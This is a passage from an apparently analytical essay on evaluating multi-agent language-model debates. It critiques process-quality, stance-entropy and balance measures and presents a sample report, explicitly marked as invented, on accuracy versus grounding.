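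Pitre and colleagues then tested the measures on 100 exam questions with known answers. The average process score had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with correctness, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high process scores ended on the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores.

This seems to favour the weak form of the inference, but there are two reasons for caution. A group that starts with a wrong majority can hardly recover unless somebody switches, and the engagement measure counts switches, so part of the gap between 74% and 40% comes from how engagement is measured. The model that rates the explanations may also give an explanation higher marks because its answer is right. Accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures, so a designer shouldn't simply try to maximise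 them.

A more basic problem is that responsiveness can't distinguish persuasion from conformity. Suppose two agents answer B and a third answers A. If the third switches to B, the switch counts as responsive because B had more support than A among its peers. If one of the first two instead switches to A after reading the third agent's argument, the switch doesn't count, because A and B each had one supporter among its peers. The measure therefore counts switches to the majority answer but not switches to a lone dissenter's answer, which are better evidence that an argument mattered.

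Weighting by explanation quality doesn't solve this. Agent C in the veradine debate would probably get a high rating for the reason it borrowed from A, while the candid version of C would probably get a low one.

The formula for balance, which compares the largest one-round fall in disagreement with the total fall over the debate, also gives odd results. If no agent changes position, both falls are zero and the formula gives a perfect score of 1. If disagreement falls by the same amount in every round, a three-round debate scores 0.5 and a five-round debate scores 0.75. Evaluators should therefore compare balance only between debates of the same length, and publish the agents' positions alongside it.

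Pitre and colleagues state that their measures don't certify an outcome as correct, unbiased or safe to use. The measures are most useful for finding debates to read closely, such as those in which one agent had nearly all the influence. They add that a right answer with a low process score may come from domination or luck, while a wrong answer with a high score may follow a reasonable discussion of a hard question. Combining correctness with process quality gives the same four cells as before, with process quality in place of grounding.

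Wan and colleagues call for evaluations of which "facts, uncertainties, and legitimate disagreements survive interaction". They measure disagreement with stance entropy, which depends on how evenly the agents divide between yes and no. For six agents, it is 1 bit if they split three to three, 0.65 bits if they split five to one, and zero if they are unanimous. A fall in entropy is desirable when the evidence settles the question but worrying when it doesn't. Stance entropy also doesn't measure disagreement about reasons, since agents can give the same verdict while disputing what the evidence shows.

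A list of the points the agents dropped would be more informative. The evaluator could record every point disputed in the first round and mark whether the agents resolved it, left it open or stopped mentioning it. If one agent objected that the patients on veradine were older, readers could then see whether anyone answered. Wan and colleagues suggest that future systems keep shared records of evidence and track caveats explicitly, which would make this list easy to produce. They also acknowledge that some compression is necessary, so the evaluator has to judge which omissions change the meaning.

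Some 2026 studies already publish parts of such a report. Keramati and colleagues planned something close to the four-cell design, although their results so far don't include accuracy. Wan and colleagues report retention after every round. Bao and colleagues report only accuracy in their main table, but separately analyse what agents write, how their answers change and how the group reaches consensus.

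### A sample report

The system, benchmark and numbers in this example are invented. Three copies of one model judge whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. They debate for three rounds and then vote. The evaluator ran 410 debates, excluded ten in which an agent gave no verdict, and scored one randomly chosen agent from each of the other 400. A response counts as grounded only if every statement in it follows from the passage.

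| Condition | Right, grounded | Right, not grounded | Wrong, grounded | Wrong, not grounded | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, ordinary prompt | 208 | 76 | 56 | 60 | 3.1 |
| Debate, round 1 | 180 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 4.4 |
| Debate, round 3 | 168 | 144 | 24 | 64 | 5.2 |
| Round-1 answers, revised alone twice | 186 | 122 | 42 | 50 | 4.0 |
| Round 3, unanimous debates only | 130 | 120 | 10 | 40 | 5.2 |

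| Other item | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Meaning measured | Grounding, with a separate causal test |
| What agents read after round 1 | The claim, the passage and their peers' latest replies |
| Share of claims that the passage supports | 87% in every condition |
| Deciding fact from the passage | Present in 94% of transcripts and 78% of final replies |
| Human check | Two raters agreed on 88 of 100 responses (kappa 0.76) |
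| Causal test | 40 cases in which an agent switched to the right answer, rerun 20 times per condition |
| Switching rate in the causal test | 25% alone, 72% with peers' messages, 66% with the same verdicts and flawed arguments |

Accuracy rose from 71% for a single agent to 78% after debate. Agents that revised their answers on their own reached 77%, so these results don't show that reading peers' arguments improved accuracy.

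The share of grounded responses fell from 66% for the single agent to 48% after debate. Eleven of those 18 points were lost in round 1, before the agents read one another's replies, so the debate prompt accounts for more of the fall than the exchange does. During the debate, right answers rose from 280 to 312, but answers that were both right and grounded fell from 180 to 168. The agents could still read the passage in every round, so the data processing bound did not make this fall inevitable.

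The number of claims per response may explain why this happened. If 87% of claims are supported and the unsupported ones occur at random, a response with 3.1 claims has about a 65% chance of containing only supported claims, and one with 5.2 claims has about a 48% chance. These figures almost match the results. The debaters apparently had more chances to include an unsupported claim because they made more claims, not because they were more careless about each one. An evaluator who published only the grounded share would have missed this.

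In the causal test, peers' messages raised the switching rate from 25% to 72%, but replacing their arguments with flawed ones lowered it only to 66%. Most of the peers' effect therefore didn't depend on the quality of their arguments. The evaluator would have to rerun the test without the passage to find out whether the agents followed the verdicts or reread the passage and found their own reasons.

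When all three agents agreed on the right answer, 52% of the scored responses were grounded, compared with 41% in all other debates. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 1 to 21 points, which modestly supports the weak form of the inference. Still, 48% of the scored responses were not grounded even when the agents agreed on the right answer. A user without an answer key sees only that the agents agree. In this system, 83% of unanimous verdicts were right, but only 43% of the responses behind all unanimous verdicts were both right and fully supported by the passage.
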